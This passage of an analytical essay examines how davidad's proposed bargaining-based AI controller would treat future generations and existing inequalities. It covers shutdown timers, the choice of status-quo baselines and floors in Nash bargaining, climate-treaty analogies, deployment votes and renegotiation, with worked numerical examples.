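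Voting can protect later people even if nobody speaks for them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (*Cooperating with the future*, 2014) gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. When people chose individually, 68% of them took a fair share or less, but of the 18 pools that had a second group, only 4 survived the first, and none lasted until the fourth. When the group voted, and everyone had to take the median of the five proposed amounts, all 20 pools survived throughout.

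Voting worked because most people were willing to leave something for later generations and the vote stopped a greedy minority from taking more. It worked much less well when it bound only three of the five participants. In simulations based on the participants' choices, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting and 1.5% under partial voting. A founding coalition whose agreement did not bind a few powerful countries would have a similar weakness.

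These results have held up. FORRT's atlas of replications lists a successful one from 2018 on its page *Cooperating with the future*. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports the same effect among 415 online participants, including when participants knew only that the pool would collapse somewhere between 30 and 50 units. But no one could earn more than a dollar from the pool, so leaving some of it for strangers cost them little.

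In the Japanese and Bangladeshi games, the representative had to persuade the other members, but a bargaining solver would apply F's weight even if she persuaded nobody. The experiments are therefore more useful for judging whether a stand-in stays loyal and whether role-play would change the goals living parties give the elicitors.

Japanese towns have tried the method on real decisions. Slides published by the Tokyo Foundation (2019) describe how Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, drew up a plan for 2060 in six meetings where residents negotiated with others who played the people of that year. The slides also list the cities of Suita, Matsumoto and Uji and the national finance ministry as users of the method. In 2017, 26 Yahaba residents played both roles in turn, wearing festival coats when they spoke as people of 2050. Their questionnaire answers showed more concern for later generations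 over time, but there was no comparison group, and only 20 people took part in the last session. *Changes in Perception and the Effects of Personal Attributes in Decision-making* (Hara, Naya and colleagues, 2022) describes how residents and city officials in Suita used the method in 2019 to discuss an environmental plan. It is too early to know whether future residents of these towns will be happy with the results.

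### Public offices for future people

A permanent office can defend future people for longer than a workshop can, but living politicians create it and can abolish it. In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as its commissioner for future generations. He could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and call for a halt to projects that threatened serious environmental damage. A reform in 2012 merged his office into the general ombudsman's, and his successors have been deputies with weaker powers. Israel's parliament had a similar commissioner from 2001 to 2006 and did not appoint another when his term ended.

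The Welsh commissioner has lasted longer. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and the commissioner advises them and reviews their work. Public bodies must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them with good reason. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019 because of its cost and its effects on the environment. It is unclear how much her opposition contributed to that decision. Welsh ministers also appoint the commissioner, who is supposed to criticise their government on behalf of future people.

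Three offices are too few to establish a pattern, but the one that survived intact had the least power to obstruct others. F's seat would be at greater risk because it would take part of the surplus from every living party. The founders could make the seat hard to abolish, but that would also make it harder for living people to remove a representative who used the future as an excuse to pursue her own aims.

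United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding, in September 2024. In it, they took note of a proposal for a special envoy and scheduled a review for the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised that fairness between generations should guide the interpretation of states' duties on climate change. These steps may help living people argue on behalf of later generations, but neither gives future people a vote or a veto.

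### A controller with a time limit

davidad's shutdown timer could avoid much of this difficulty. If a controller runs for a week, the only new people who live under it are the roughly 2.5 million babies born that week. Their parents have already conceived them, so the controller cannot change who they are, and the ordinary floor can protect them. When the timer expires, the people then alive can choose new parties and start again. Nobody has to guess what the people of 2150 will want, because they can bargain for themselves.

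A short limit also makes it less important to get the goals exactly right. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about finding conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They warn that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky. Under a limit of several decades, which davidad suggested in 2022, billions of people would be born under terms they had no part in agreeing.

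The objection is that later people can choose only from what earlier controllers have left. A week is long enough to release an engineered organism or destroy a country's factories. The plan allows people to "revert" the top-level policy by deleting it and repeating the process, but this would not undo physical damage such as a drained aquifer. Kolly and Segerie also mention a limit that would make the controller respect the boundaries of existing entities, but that limit does not cover people who have not yet been conceived.

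The timer could make matters worse, because the scoring function ignores everything after the deadline. A policy that used up C's groundwater on the last day would not be penalized. The designers could prevent this with an exit condition, like the clause in a lease that requires a tenant to leave a house in good repair. The function would check the state of aquifers, species and political institutions just before the deadline, so the controller would still have no reason to continue past it. But living people would have to write the condition, and they would face the same difficulties as in choosing minimum standards.

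Small losses could also accumulate over repeated runs. If each weekly controller may use 1% of the groundwater it starts with, about 41% will be gone after a year. Measuring every run against the original level would prevent this, provided that the living parties could not reset that level.

A time limit is therefore much better at correcting mistakes about what later people want than at preventing physical losses. Some effects of the controller's actions would also outlast the limit. A controller meant to end the period of acute risk from AI has to ensure that nobody builds a catastrophically dangerous system after it stops, and later generations would inherit whatever changes that required.

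## Whether the status-quo floor entrenches existing distributions

A status-quo floor that stops the controller from draining C's groundwater also stops it from reducing A's wealth. In the running example, A starts with 60 of the 100 units, B with 30 and C with 10. A strict floor forbids any policy that leaves A with fewer than 60 units, however A acquired them. A rule *entrenches* an existing distribution of wealth or power when it takes that distribution as its starting point and preserves it. How far the floor entrenches A's position depends partly on what "status quo" means, and davidad has used that phrase and similar ones for at least four things.

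### Four meanings of the status quo

In 2022, davidad suggested guaranteeing people's previous standard of living. *A list of core AI safety problems* instead sets the floor at a world without superintelligence, valued both by each person and on an impersonal measure of well-being. It also penalises divergence from the world's expected course.

These meanings give different results when the world is changing. Suppose C has 10 units today but would have only 5 in ten years because its climate is becoming drier, while A would grow from 60 to 70.

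| Meaning of "status quo" | Effect on C | Effect on A |
|---|---|---|
| Previous standard of living | Keeps at least 10 units | Keeps at least 60 units |
| Own valuation of a world without superintelligence | Gets something it considers as good as having 5 units | Gets something it considers as good as having 70 units |
| Impersonal well-being in that world | Gets the health, income and safety that 5 units would bring | Gets the health, income and safety that 70 units would bring |
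| Penalty for diverging from the expected course | No guarantee, and a policy that saves C from the drought loses points | No guarantee, and a policy that changes A's wealth in either direction loses points |

A floor set at the previous standard of living protects C better than one set at the forecast, but it lets the controller take the 10 units that A expects to gain. If everyone were getting richer, it would protect all three groups less than the forecast would.

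The penalty is the most conservative of the four, since it applies even to rescuing C. Designers could limit it to changes that are irrelevant to the controller's task. davidad wanted the world model to be deeply uncertain about human behaviour, so that leaving people alone would be the controller's best way to avoid divergence. But the same uncertainty makes the floor harder to set, because setting it requires a forecast of what people would do without superintelligence. If one forecast gives A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 units, another gives them 70, 20 and 5, and forecasters cannot choose between the two, a floor that holds under both has to guarantee 70, 30 and 10. Splitting the remaining 50 units equally then gives A about 87, B 47 and C 27. Caution therefore helps A here, because only A gets more under the second forecast.

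### How the choice of baseline changes the bargain

Philosophers who derive moral rules from mutually beneficial agreements face the same question. In *Getting the Baseline Right*, Viminitz (2016) observes that they all think it irrational to accept a division that makes one worse off, but disagree about the baseline for "worse off". It could be how the parties would have fared if they had never met or, as Viminitz prefers, how they would fare if they failed to agree. Under the first baseline, A could not have taken C's land. Under the second, A still has the land and may keep racing to build its own superintelligence.

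With linear utility and the baseline as the disagreement point, party $i$ ends with

$$x_i = b_i + \frac{160 - (b_A + b_B + b_C)}{3}$$

where $b_i$ is its baseline. A party that adds one unit to its own baseline therefore ends with two thirds of a unit more, and each of the others loses a third. The table applies the formula to four baselines. In the race, A has a 60% chance of winning the whole surplus, and otherwise a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing.

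| Baseline | Baseline for A, B and C | Bargain, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast without the controller | 60, 30, 10 | 80, 50, 30 |
| Second forecast without the controller | 70, 20, 5 | 92, 42, 27 |
| The race, on average | 72, 18, 6 | 93, 39, 27 |
| First forecast, after A returns 20 units of land to C | 40, 30, 30 | 60, 50, 50 |

All four bargains would satisfy a floor set by the first forecast, since each leaves A with at least 60 units, B with at least 30 and C with at least 10. The floor alone therefore preserves much less of the existing distribution than people might expect. Most of the difference comes from using the same baseline as the disagreement point, and the designers could choose a different disagreement point.

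### What the bargain preserves

In the standard bargain, each group gains 20 units, so A remains 50 units ahead of C. Relative inequality falls, because A goes from having six times as much as C to 2.7 times as much. Whether this counts as entrenchment depends on what people use the resources for. If A and C are bidding for the same piece of land, the 50-unit gap may matter most. For most other purposes, C is much closer to A than before.

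The result is less favourable to C if utility is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of a group's resources is worth the same to it. This is a common assumption about money, and it makes an extra unit worth six times as much to C as to A at the start. With the floor as the disagreement point, the Nash solution then maximises

$$\ln\frac{x_A}{60} \times \ln\frac{x_B}{30} \times \ln\frac{x_C}{10}$$

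where the three final holdings add up to 160. The best division is about 83, 51 and 27, so A gains 23 units, B 21 and C 17. The richest group gains most, even though it needs the extra units least.

If the parties start with equal gains of 20 units and one unit moves from C to A, A's utility gain rises by about 4% because it was small (0.29), while C's falls by only about 3% because it was large (1.10). The product of the gains rises because A's percentage increase is larger than C's percentage decrease, so the solver keeps moving units to A until the percentages match. This is the disadvantage that Garrido-Merchán describes for risk-averse parties, and here C has it because it is poor.

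The random dictator gives a similar result. With logarithmic utility, a one-in-three chance of the whole surplus is worth as much to A as having 75.6 units for certain. The equivalent amounts for B and C are 43.3 and 19.1. The lottery would leave C with 30 units on average, so the risk reduces the lottery's value to C by about 11 units. It reduces the value to A by only about 4, because A still has 60 units if it loses. The three certain amounts add up to 138, leaving 22 units to bargain over, and the final division is about 83, 51 and 26.

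| Outcome, rounded | A | B | C | A's lead over C | A's holdings as a multiple of C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 6.0 |
| Linear utility | 80 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 2.7 |
| Logarithmic utility, measured from the floor | 83 | 51 | 27 | 56 | 3.1 |
| Logarithmic utility, measured from the random dictator | 83 | 51 | 26 | 57 | 3.2 |
| Equal percentage growth | 96 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 6.0 |

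Replacing the Nash solution with the egalitarian solution, which Garrido-Merchán also describes, could make matters worse, even though it sounds fairer. The egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain in utility as large as possible. With logarithmic utility, a 60% rise is worth the same to every group, so this rule gives each of them 60% more. C gains only 6 units (last row of the table), and the groups remain as unequal in relative terms as before.

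The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2024), in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, describes the same pattern in ordinary negotiations. Like Brighouse and Fleurbaey, he thinks power should be proportional to stakes, but in practice the person with the least at stake often has the most power because they can most easily walk away. A worker who needs a job to eat will accept terms that an employer with many applicants would refuse. A bargaining solver's formula gives the comfortable party a similar advantage, even though nobody walks away.

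### Why mutual gains may be unjust

In 1958, John Rawls criticised the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's attempt to find fair divisions with bargaining theory, arguing that giving people shares according to their threats is not fairness. Braithwaite had considered two neighbours, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano. Matthew would rather they both play at once than have silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play whatever Luke does, and Braithwaite's method gave him 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

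davidad's floor is less exposed to this objection than Braithwaite's method, because A cannot gain anything by threatening to push C below its baseline. But if the designers used the race as the baseline, A would get 93 units instead of 80 because it was willing to gamble with everyone's lives. Even with a baseline that contains no threats, logarithmic utility rewards A for being able to manage without a deal.

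The political philosopher Brian Barry made a broader attack on "justice as mutual advantage", the view that rules are just if everyone does better under them than without an agreement. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 127* illustrates his argument with delivery drivers who skip their breaks because an algorithm would penalise them for resting. Both sides gain, since the platform gets more deliveries and the drivers get paid, but the drivers accept the arrangement mainly because they lack alternatives. As Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* explains, Barry thought that an arrangement could be stable, benefit everyone and still be unjust. He wanted rules that people could accept from an impartial point of view, regardless of their bargaining power.

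Albert Weale thinks that justice can involve both mutual advantage and impartiality, while *Democratic justice and contractarian injustice* argues that the two are incompatible. For a controller, they conflict less than this argument suggests, because designers could use mutual advantage to set the floor and an impartial standard to divide the gains. In the seized-land example, the division of 60, 50 and 50 corrects the theft without leaving anyone below the first forecast.

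This works only if the surplus is large enough. If A had taken 35 of its units from C instead of 20, the corrected baseline would be 25, 30 and 45, and the bargain would be 45, 50 and 65. The floor would block this result because A would lose 15 units. The floor therefore protects large thefts better than small ones, because A's share of the gains is less likely to cover a larger debt.

Britain faced a problem of this kind when it abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s. Parliament paid the slave owners £20 million for the loss of what the law called their property, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. A floor measured from the owners' position in 1833 would have required some compensation for them. The payment helped the law pass, but by making it Parliament treated ownership of people as a legitimate starting point.

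People who profit from the present order may also be impossible to compensate. A dictator loses from any policy that lets his people choose their government. Unlike the fanatics in Cederborg's example, he can consider himself worse off without hating anyone. If the floor relies on his own judgment of whether he is worse off, he can veto free elections for millions of people.

### Starting from here

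In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the economist James Buchanan (1975) wrote that reformers must start from the status quo ("we start from here") because no other rules exist. He denied that this was a defence of the existing rules, and said that almost anyone would prefer some alternative. He asked how people could get from the present arrangement to a better one by agreement.

Buchanan also explained why the rich might give up some of what they have. Suppose two people would have 10 units and 2 units if they lived without laws and fought over goods. Agreeing to disarm saves each of them 5 units, so they have 15 and 7. Years later, the richer person believes that a new fight would leave them with 6 units each. He may then accept a change to 13 and 9, because a smaller claim that the other person respects is better than a larger one that could collapse.

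This account suggests that existing distributions are less fixed than they look. But in Buchanan's three-person version, the richest person has no reason to make concessions as long as he trusts the state to enforce his claims. Similarly, if a controller reliably protected A's 60 units, A would no longer fear losing them and would have less reason to share. The floor might therefore entrench A's wealth more firmly than the status quo does, because wealthy groups today have to worry about elections, strikes and revolutions.

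According to Econlib's *Lessons and Challenges in The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan did not assume that people come to the bargain with equal resources. They are equal only in their freedom to say yes or no. That freedom is worth less to C than to A, because saying no leaves C with 10 units and A with 60. But C's freedom to refuse still stops A and B from outvoting C.

For C, this protection is the best argument for a floor. A already has lawyers, money and perhaps an army to defend its property, whereas C may have only the rule. Designers could protect C alone, but A might then refuse to take part. A prefers the ordinary bargain to the race only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above one in three, and every unit the designers take from A raises that threshold.

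### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a starting point between Buchanan's and an equal division. It excludes anything that people gained by making others worse off. He called this condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier (1986) rejected Buchanan's starting point because it includes whatever people have won by force. He also rejected John Harsanyi's proposal to start from what each side could threaten to impose on the other. Gauthier argued that fair procedures produce an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*).

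The proviso would remove the seized land from A's baseline. It would also rule out using the race as the baseline, because A would be improving its prospects by exposing B and C to a 40% risk of catastrophe. But it would not make the groups equal. If A's remaining 40 units came from good harvests and useful inventions, A could keep them, and a group that had settled on an oilfield by luck could keep its oil wealth too.

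This baseline is more defensible than the status quo but much harder to calculate. Somebody would have to decide how much of A's wealth came from harming others, perhaps several generations ago, and what C would have done with the land. A might also reject the result. Gauthier thought accepting the proviso was rational only for those who expected to benefit from cooperating, so a group that could build the controller without C would have little reason to return C's land first.

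### When the gains are very large

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could make such disputes much less important. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018) considers a future in which people have a thousand times as many resources as they do now. His 2024 article of the same name uses logarithmic utility to show why people would be less tempted to take an unfair share.

A party has far less to gain from starting a war over the division if the total will grow enormously. Suppose two parties have 50 units each and utility is logarithmic in units. If the total grows by half, to 150, a party can more than double its gain in utility by taking 90% of the total rather than half. If the total grows a thousandfold, taking 90% rather than half increases the gain by only about 9%. Suppose also that a party that tries to take the larger share and fails is left with its original 50 units. With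 growth of 50%, the attempt is worth making even if it has a 59% chance of failing. With thousandfold growth, it is not worth making if the chance of failing is above 8%.

Very large gains also weaken the advantage that the Nash solution gives to the rich. If the total in the running example rises from 100 to 100,000 units and utility is logarithmic, A gets about 36,800, B 33,600 and C 29,600, so A's lead nearly disappears in relative terms. The floor alone doesn't ensure this result, because it would also allow A to take 99,960 units and leave B with 30 and C with 10. Drexler's talk allows differences in relative wealth to persist, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

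Drexler acknowledges that some goods are valuable because other people have less of them. A thousandfold increase in production would not create a thousand times as many houses overlooking the same bay. He also notes that people judge gains relative to what they have now, so doubling an ordinary income may matter more to them than doubling an enormous windfall. This strengthens his case for sharing a windfall, but it also makes the argument depend on people believing in the windfall before they fight over what already exists.

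davidad's controller might not produce such gains. His 2023 list aims to prevent catastrophes and perhaps to carry out a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, so that humanity has time to work out something more ambitious. Its main benefit would be safety, which everyone can enjoy without dividing it up. A bargain about safety is easier to reach than a bargain about wealth, but it would leave the existing distribution of wealth almost untouched.

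### Climate treaties as a test

Governments have negotiated over climate change for decades, though some are much richer than others. In *International Paretianism*, Posner and Weisbach (2013) argue that a workable climate treaty must benefit at least one state and leave no member worse off than in the status quo. They see this Pareto standard as a condition for getting states to sign, but consider it too strict as a moral principle because it would block a vaccine that helped thousands of people but slightly injured a few whom nobody could identify and compensate.

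Posner and Weisbach's evidence is that nearly all successful treaties meet the condition. The United States supported the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, after concluding that even acting alone would be in its interest. Human rights treaties look like an exception, but they reply that most democracies already complied with these treaties and most authoritarian governments ignored them. This record supports a prediction about what governments will sign, but it doesn't show that the treaties were good for everyone, since a government may count the interests of only a few of its citizens.

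Under the strict condition, if a climate treaty would cost the United States more than it gained, somebody would have to make up the difference. Posner and Weisbach accept that the payments could come from very poor and vulnerable countries such as Bangladesh. Kelleher, in *Eric A. Posner and David Weisbach, Climate Change Justice*, a 2016 review of their book, calls this dreadful. He also points out that the promise of gains for all depends on measuring losses by what people would pay to avoid them. A poor farmer can pay very little to save his home, so his loss counts as small. If losses were measured in years of healthy life, there might be no treaty that left every country better off. Christiano, by contrast, argues that Bangladesh's people should have more say per person than Americans because they have more at stake.

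A controller with a large surplus would not need payments from the poor. In the running example, A ends up with at least 60 units while everyone else gains. But if the controller shut down A's AI industry and produced little new wealth, A might demand compensation from C, just as the United States might demand it from Bangladesh. Whether A had a claim would depend on the baseline. Under a baseline without superintelligence, A could not demand compensation for the profits it had hoped to make from superintelligence.

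Another critic, Paul Baer, objected that Posner and Weisbach treat the status quo as legitimate. They replied that they only assume the world will stay in the status quo unless states agree to leave it. This is a good answer from people predicting how governments will behave, but a weaker one from the designers of a bargaining solver, because they choose the disagreement point and write it into the program.

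Emission permits show how such a choice can reward past behaviour. Suppose A, B and C emit 60, 30 and 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and agree to halve the total. If they allocate permits by past emissions, A gets 30 million, B 15 million and C 5 million. If they allocate them equally per person, using the earlier populations of 10, 30 and 60 million, A gets 5 million, B 15 million and C 30 million. Allocating by past emissions makes the change easier for existing factories, but it also gives the largest polluter the most valuable share of permits.

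Governments have often based emission allowances on past emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrial countries' limits as percentages of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. Russia's industry had collapsed since then, so its limit was far above its emissions, and it could sell the difference. When the European Union began its carbon market in 2005, governments gave away most permits, largely according to past emissions. Many power companies then charged their customers for the value of permits they had received for free.

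Kelleher reports that Posner and Weisbach argue against making countries pay for their historical emissions, partly because most of the people responsible are dead and many did not know they were causing harm. They also oppose equal permits per person, which would favour populous countries that have little to lose from climate change. They would rather give more permits to poor countries with a lot to lose, but accept that even this plan would fail their own test of what states will sign.

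### Holding out for a larger share

A state that wants only to avoid losses will accept any treaty that leaves it slightly better off, but a self-interested state will try to get as much of the surplus as it can. Posner and Weisbach recognise this objection and do not know whether it is correct. They suggest that voters may punish leaders for a loss but not for accepting a smaller gain than was available.

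They consider what would happen if India's public demanded a large payment as a condition of joining a climate treaty. If the demand is smaller than the surplus from the treaty, the other countries can pay it and still gain. If it is larger, no treaty is possible. Moral arguments can make agreement harder, because the surplus is finite and there is no obvious limit to what people may feel others owe them.

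In the running example, suppose A will accept no less than 90 units, B no less than 50 and C no less than 30. Each demand could be met on its own, but together they require 170 units and only 160 exist. All three groups would then miss a bargain that could have made each of them better off. The Nash formula prevents haggling inside the solver, but A can still refuse beforehand to supply its chips until the designers give it a larger weight.

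Holding out can also shift the burden of an injustice to the wrong people. Suppose C demands its 20 units of land back and a third of the remaining surplus, while A refuses to accept less than 80 units. C then ends with about 43 units, A with 80 and B with 37. Most of C's compensation for the land A took comes out of B's share, because B was the only group that made no demand.

The 2015 Paris Agreement avoided much of this problem by letting each country set its own target. Nearly every country joined, but their combined targets fall well short of the agreement's goals, and the United States has left twice. A controller meant to prevent a catastrophe could not rely on each country to decide how much safety to provide.

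### Other floors

Designers who reject the status-quo floor could start from basic needs. In a text published by the Don Dunstan Foundation (2018), Martha Nussbaum argues that no contract for mutual advantage can give an adequate account of global justice, and that people should begin with what every human being needs to live a fully human life. Under her theory, people have a claim even if they have nothing to offer in exchange.

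The table compares five starting points, each used as both the floor and the disagreement point. It assumes linear utility, equal weights, and basic needs of 0.4 units per million people. The last column shows the probability A must assign to a catastrophe before it prefers the bargain to a race it would otherwise be sure to win.

| Starting point | What it protects | Levels for A, B and C | Bargain, rounded | Risk at which A would join |
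|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Existing holdings, however people acquired them | 60, 30, 10 | 80, 50, 30 | 33% |
| Basic needs | Enough for everyone to live on | 4, 12, 24 | 44, 52, 64 | 63% |
| Equal division among people | An equal claim to resources | 10, 30, 60 | 30, 50, 80 | 75% |
| Holdings corrected for the seized land | Rightful ownership | 40, 30, 30 | 60, 50, 50 | 50% |
| Status quo or basic needs, whichever is higher | Existing holdings and enough to live on | 60, 30, 24 | 75, 45, 39 | 37% |

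A would refuse a floor based only on basic needs or equal division unless it was very frightened of the race, because either would leave it poorer. Some of C's people might refuse the basic-needs floor too. If A took their land, they may want it back as a right, and a guarantee of food and shelter would not settle that claim. Equal division would satisfy people who think nobody deserves a larger share of the world than anyone else, but anger those who worked and saved for what they own.

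A has a stronger moral reason to accept a correction of past injustice than to accept equal division, because the correction takes only what A had no right to. But A would gain nothing from that bargain compared with the first forecast. A would also have strong reason to dispute the history, and other groups would make their own claims.

Compared with the ordinary bargain, the combined floor gives A and B about 5 units less each and gives C 9 more. A would need to believe the risk is 37% instead of 33%, a small difference given how uncertain such estimates are. The combined floor is probably the best of the five for a first agreement, because it protects the poorest people without requiring any group to accept a loss, though it doesn't return the land.

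A guarantee of basic needs also improves C's position in the rest of the bargain. Christiano recommends a floor of resources partly for this reason, just as unemployment insurance lets a worker refuse a bad job. If the designers raise C's disagreement point from 10 units to 30 and utility is logarithmic, the final division changes from 83, 51 and 27 to about 74, 43 and 43.

### Welfare and power

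These floors all concern resources, which the controller can increase for everyone. But a group usually gains power over other people at another group's expense. Suppose a council controls a river, and group A has six votes, B has three and C has one. Giving C more votes or taking votes from A reduces A's influence. If the floor protected each group's influence over the council, it would forbid any redistribution of votes.

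A floor on welfare has no such effect, because A could lose its majority on the council and still have clean water, good health and more money than before. But davidad's list lets people judge a policy by their own standards, and many powerful people value power for its own sake. Unless the designers exclude losses of power, the floor would protect a ruler's command over his subjects just as it would protect a farmer's field.

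Drexler regards this as harder than ending poverty. In his 2018 talk, he says that people object to others' wealth and security because those who have them tend to use them at other people's expense. He hopes that purely defensive technology could remove this threat by making a poor country safe from a rich one. In his 2024 article, he leaves the details for later work and concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

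A floor that protected only welfare would leave C exposed to A's control. Even if C had three times its original resources, A could use its 80 units to buy the newspapers and water companies that C depends on. A better floor would protect people's power to run their own lives, such as the freedom to move, speak and refuse a job, but not their power to control others.

The line between them is often hard to draw. A company's control of its factory is part of its property and also gives it power over its workers. The line is even harder to draw for national sovereignty. If the floor protected C's sovereignty, it would stop A from taking over C's courts and schools, but it would also help C's government keep its minority's schools closed. The designers would have to guarantee C's people independence from A without protecting C's government from its own people.

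## Whether approval and renegotiation can make up for a flawed start

Whatever floor and weights the designers choose, the first bargain will probably contain mistakes that people notice only later. The 2022 plan gives stakeholders two chances to respond. They vote on the finished policy before anyone deploys it, and they can bargain again when the controller's time limit ends.

### The deployment vote

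The stakeholders would read the reports on the policy and on the world without it, then decide by a weighted majority, though davidad also allowed another rule that such a majority prefers. The go/no-go decisions in his 2024 thesis for ARIA would cover releases and publications as well as deployments.

The voters would be the same parties who bargained, and somebody would have to choose their weights in the same way. With weights of 7, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, based on their contributions, A could approve any policy alone. With weights based on population, C could, because it has 60% of the people. With equal weights, any two groups could overrule the third. A fourth group left out of the bargaining would have no vote either. The vote therefore can't correct a mistake in the list of parties or their weights.

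A majority can also approve a policy that a minority has good reason to oppose. Suppose the elicitors valued C's fishing ground at 2 units when it is worth 8 to C, and C learns from the report that the controller would take it. C votes against the policy but is outvoted by A and B. Giving every party a veto would prevent this, but it would also let any fanatic block a policy. The designers could instead let any party delay a policy once, so that the elicitors have to examine that party's objection before the majority can go ahead. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but not stop them.

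Even unanimous approval is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a badly chosen disagreement point leads the solver to propose 118 units for A, 31 for B and 11 for C. B and C each gain one unit over the baseline and would gain nothing by voting no, so they vote yes.

The vote is still useful, partly because people learn about the bargain before it. The report on the status quo lets C check the forecast behind the baseline. If the forecasters expect C to fall from 10 units to 5, C can ask why before it accepts a bargain measured from the lower figure. davidad also wanted a system that recorded each edit to the world model and the preferences, including where people had deferred to one another and where they had agreed to disagree. If the designers published these records, journalists and groups left out of the bargaining could see which objections the parties had set aside.

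The vote also gives people a chance to stop. davidad argued that if one of his main assumptions proved false, this would become clear before deployment and make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". But somebody would have to act on the warning, and the builders might be reluctant after years of work.

ARIA's 2024 call for proposals suggested guiding deployment decisions with societal risk curves, which show how often the public will accept accidents of each size. Regulators already use such curves for nuclear power and aviation. For example, people might accept an accident that kills ten once in 1,000 years, but one that kills 10,000 only once in ten million years. If people agree on the curve before they see the policy, a majority that likes the policy will find it harder to relax the standard.

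The programme's emphasis has since changed. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann drops the reference to go/no-go decisions and asks instead how institutions can keep the technology accountable and open to challenge after deployment.

### Voting on the voting rule

davidad's alternative to a weighted majority, a rule that such a majority prefers, would let stakeholders replace a bad voting rule. But the replacement might not last. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, modelled voters who each expect to support a certain share of future proposals and who choose how many votes a proposal needs. They call a rule self-stable if no other rule could win enough votes to replace it under the rule itself.

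Suppose five parties have one vote each. Three of them expect to support half of all proposed policies, the fourth expects to support a third, and the fifth expects to support one-fifth. In this model, the first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three, and the fifth prefers four. If a change needs three votes, the first three parties lower the threshold to two. If it needs two, the other two parties raise the threshold back to three. Thresholds of one, four and five would not survive either, so these parties have no self-stable rule.

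Many constitutions avoid this by making it harder to change the voting rule than to pass ordinary decisions. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has at least one such pair of rules that is stable. Requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and unanimity for changing the rule is always stable. But for a controller, unanimity would make the founders' weights almost permanent, because A could block any change that reduced its own weight.

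### Renegotiation and the moving baseline

Suppose the first controller reaches its time limit with A, B and C at 80, 50 and 30 units, and a second controller could add 40 more. If the first result becomes both the new floor and the new disagreement point, each group gains about 13 units, ending at 93, 63 and 43. A is still 50 units ahead of C, as it was before the first bargain.

Keeping the original baseline of 60, 30 and 10 gives the same result, because each group gains a third of the full 100 units. In a second 1977 paper, Kalai formalized this property as step-by-step negotiation. The parties can solve a smaller problem first and use its solution as the disagreement point for the larger one, without changing the final outcome. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, explains that the condition holds for rules that always divide gains in the same proportions.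 The Nash solution does this here because utility is linear and everyone gains equally. The parties can then accept an early deal as insurance against a later breakdown, without weakening their position in the next round.

The Nash solution doesn't have this property in general. If utility is logarithmic and the total is 200 units, the original baseline leads to about 99, 64 and 37 units. Using the first result as the baseline leads to 97, 64 and 39. C does slightly better because it is less poor at the start of the second round than it was at the start of the first.

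The last two rows of this table show that the choice matters much more when something has changed since the first bargain. Both rows use linear utility and a total of 200 units.

| Baseline for the second bargain | Levels for A, B and C | Bargain, rounded | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the first bargain | 80, 50, 30 | 93, 63, 43 | 50 |
| Original forecast | 60, 30, 10 | 93, 63, 43 | 50 |
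| Original forecast, corrected for the seized land | 40, 30, 30 | 73, 63, 63 | 10 |
| What each group could manage if the controller stopped now | 75, 35, 5 | 103, 63, 33 | 70 |

Suppose that during the first run, historians establish that A took 20 of its units from C. The corrected bargain leaves A with 73 units, which is acceptable under the original floor of 60 but not if the floor has risen to 80. The total would have to reach 220 before the correction could leave A with 80 units. If the parties renew the uncorrected bargain first, A's floor rises again to 93, and the total has to reach 260. A floor that rises at each renewal therefore makes an early injustice harder to repair.

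A rising floor can also become impossible to satisfy. If a drought cut the total from 160 units to 130, no policy could meet a raised floor of 80, 50 and 30 for the three groups. The original floor would still allow a bargain of 70, 40 and 20.

The argument for raising the floor is that people need to be able to plan. If the floor stayed at 10 units, a second controller could take away everything C gained from the first. The designers could protect enough of each group's gains to cover, for example, food, housing and health care, and leave larger holdings open to correction. A would object that the first agreement had promised it 80 units, so the founders should explain from the start which gains are provisional.

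### Whether the parties can still refuse

In the last row of the table, C has closed its own waterworks because the controller ran them better, and its engineers have found other jobs. Without the controller, C could now manage only 5 units. A, which kept its engineers and factories, could manage 75. If the designers reset the disagreement point to match these figures, C ends with 33 units instead of 43.

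C's dependence would matter even if the designers used a different baseline. C can vote against renewal, but it may be unable to cope with the result. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, make the same point about weak states and the World Trade Organization. A weak democracy formally chooses to join, but staying out would be so costly that its participation is hardly voluntary. Consent usually has to be voluntary to make an institution legitimate. C's vote for a second controller would therefore be weaker evidence of consent than its vote for the first.

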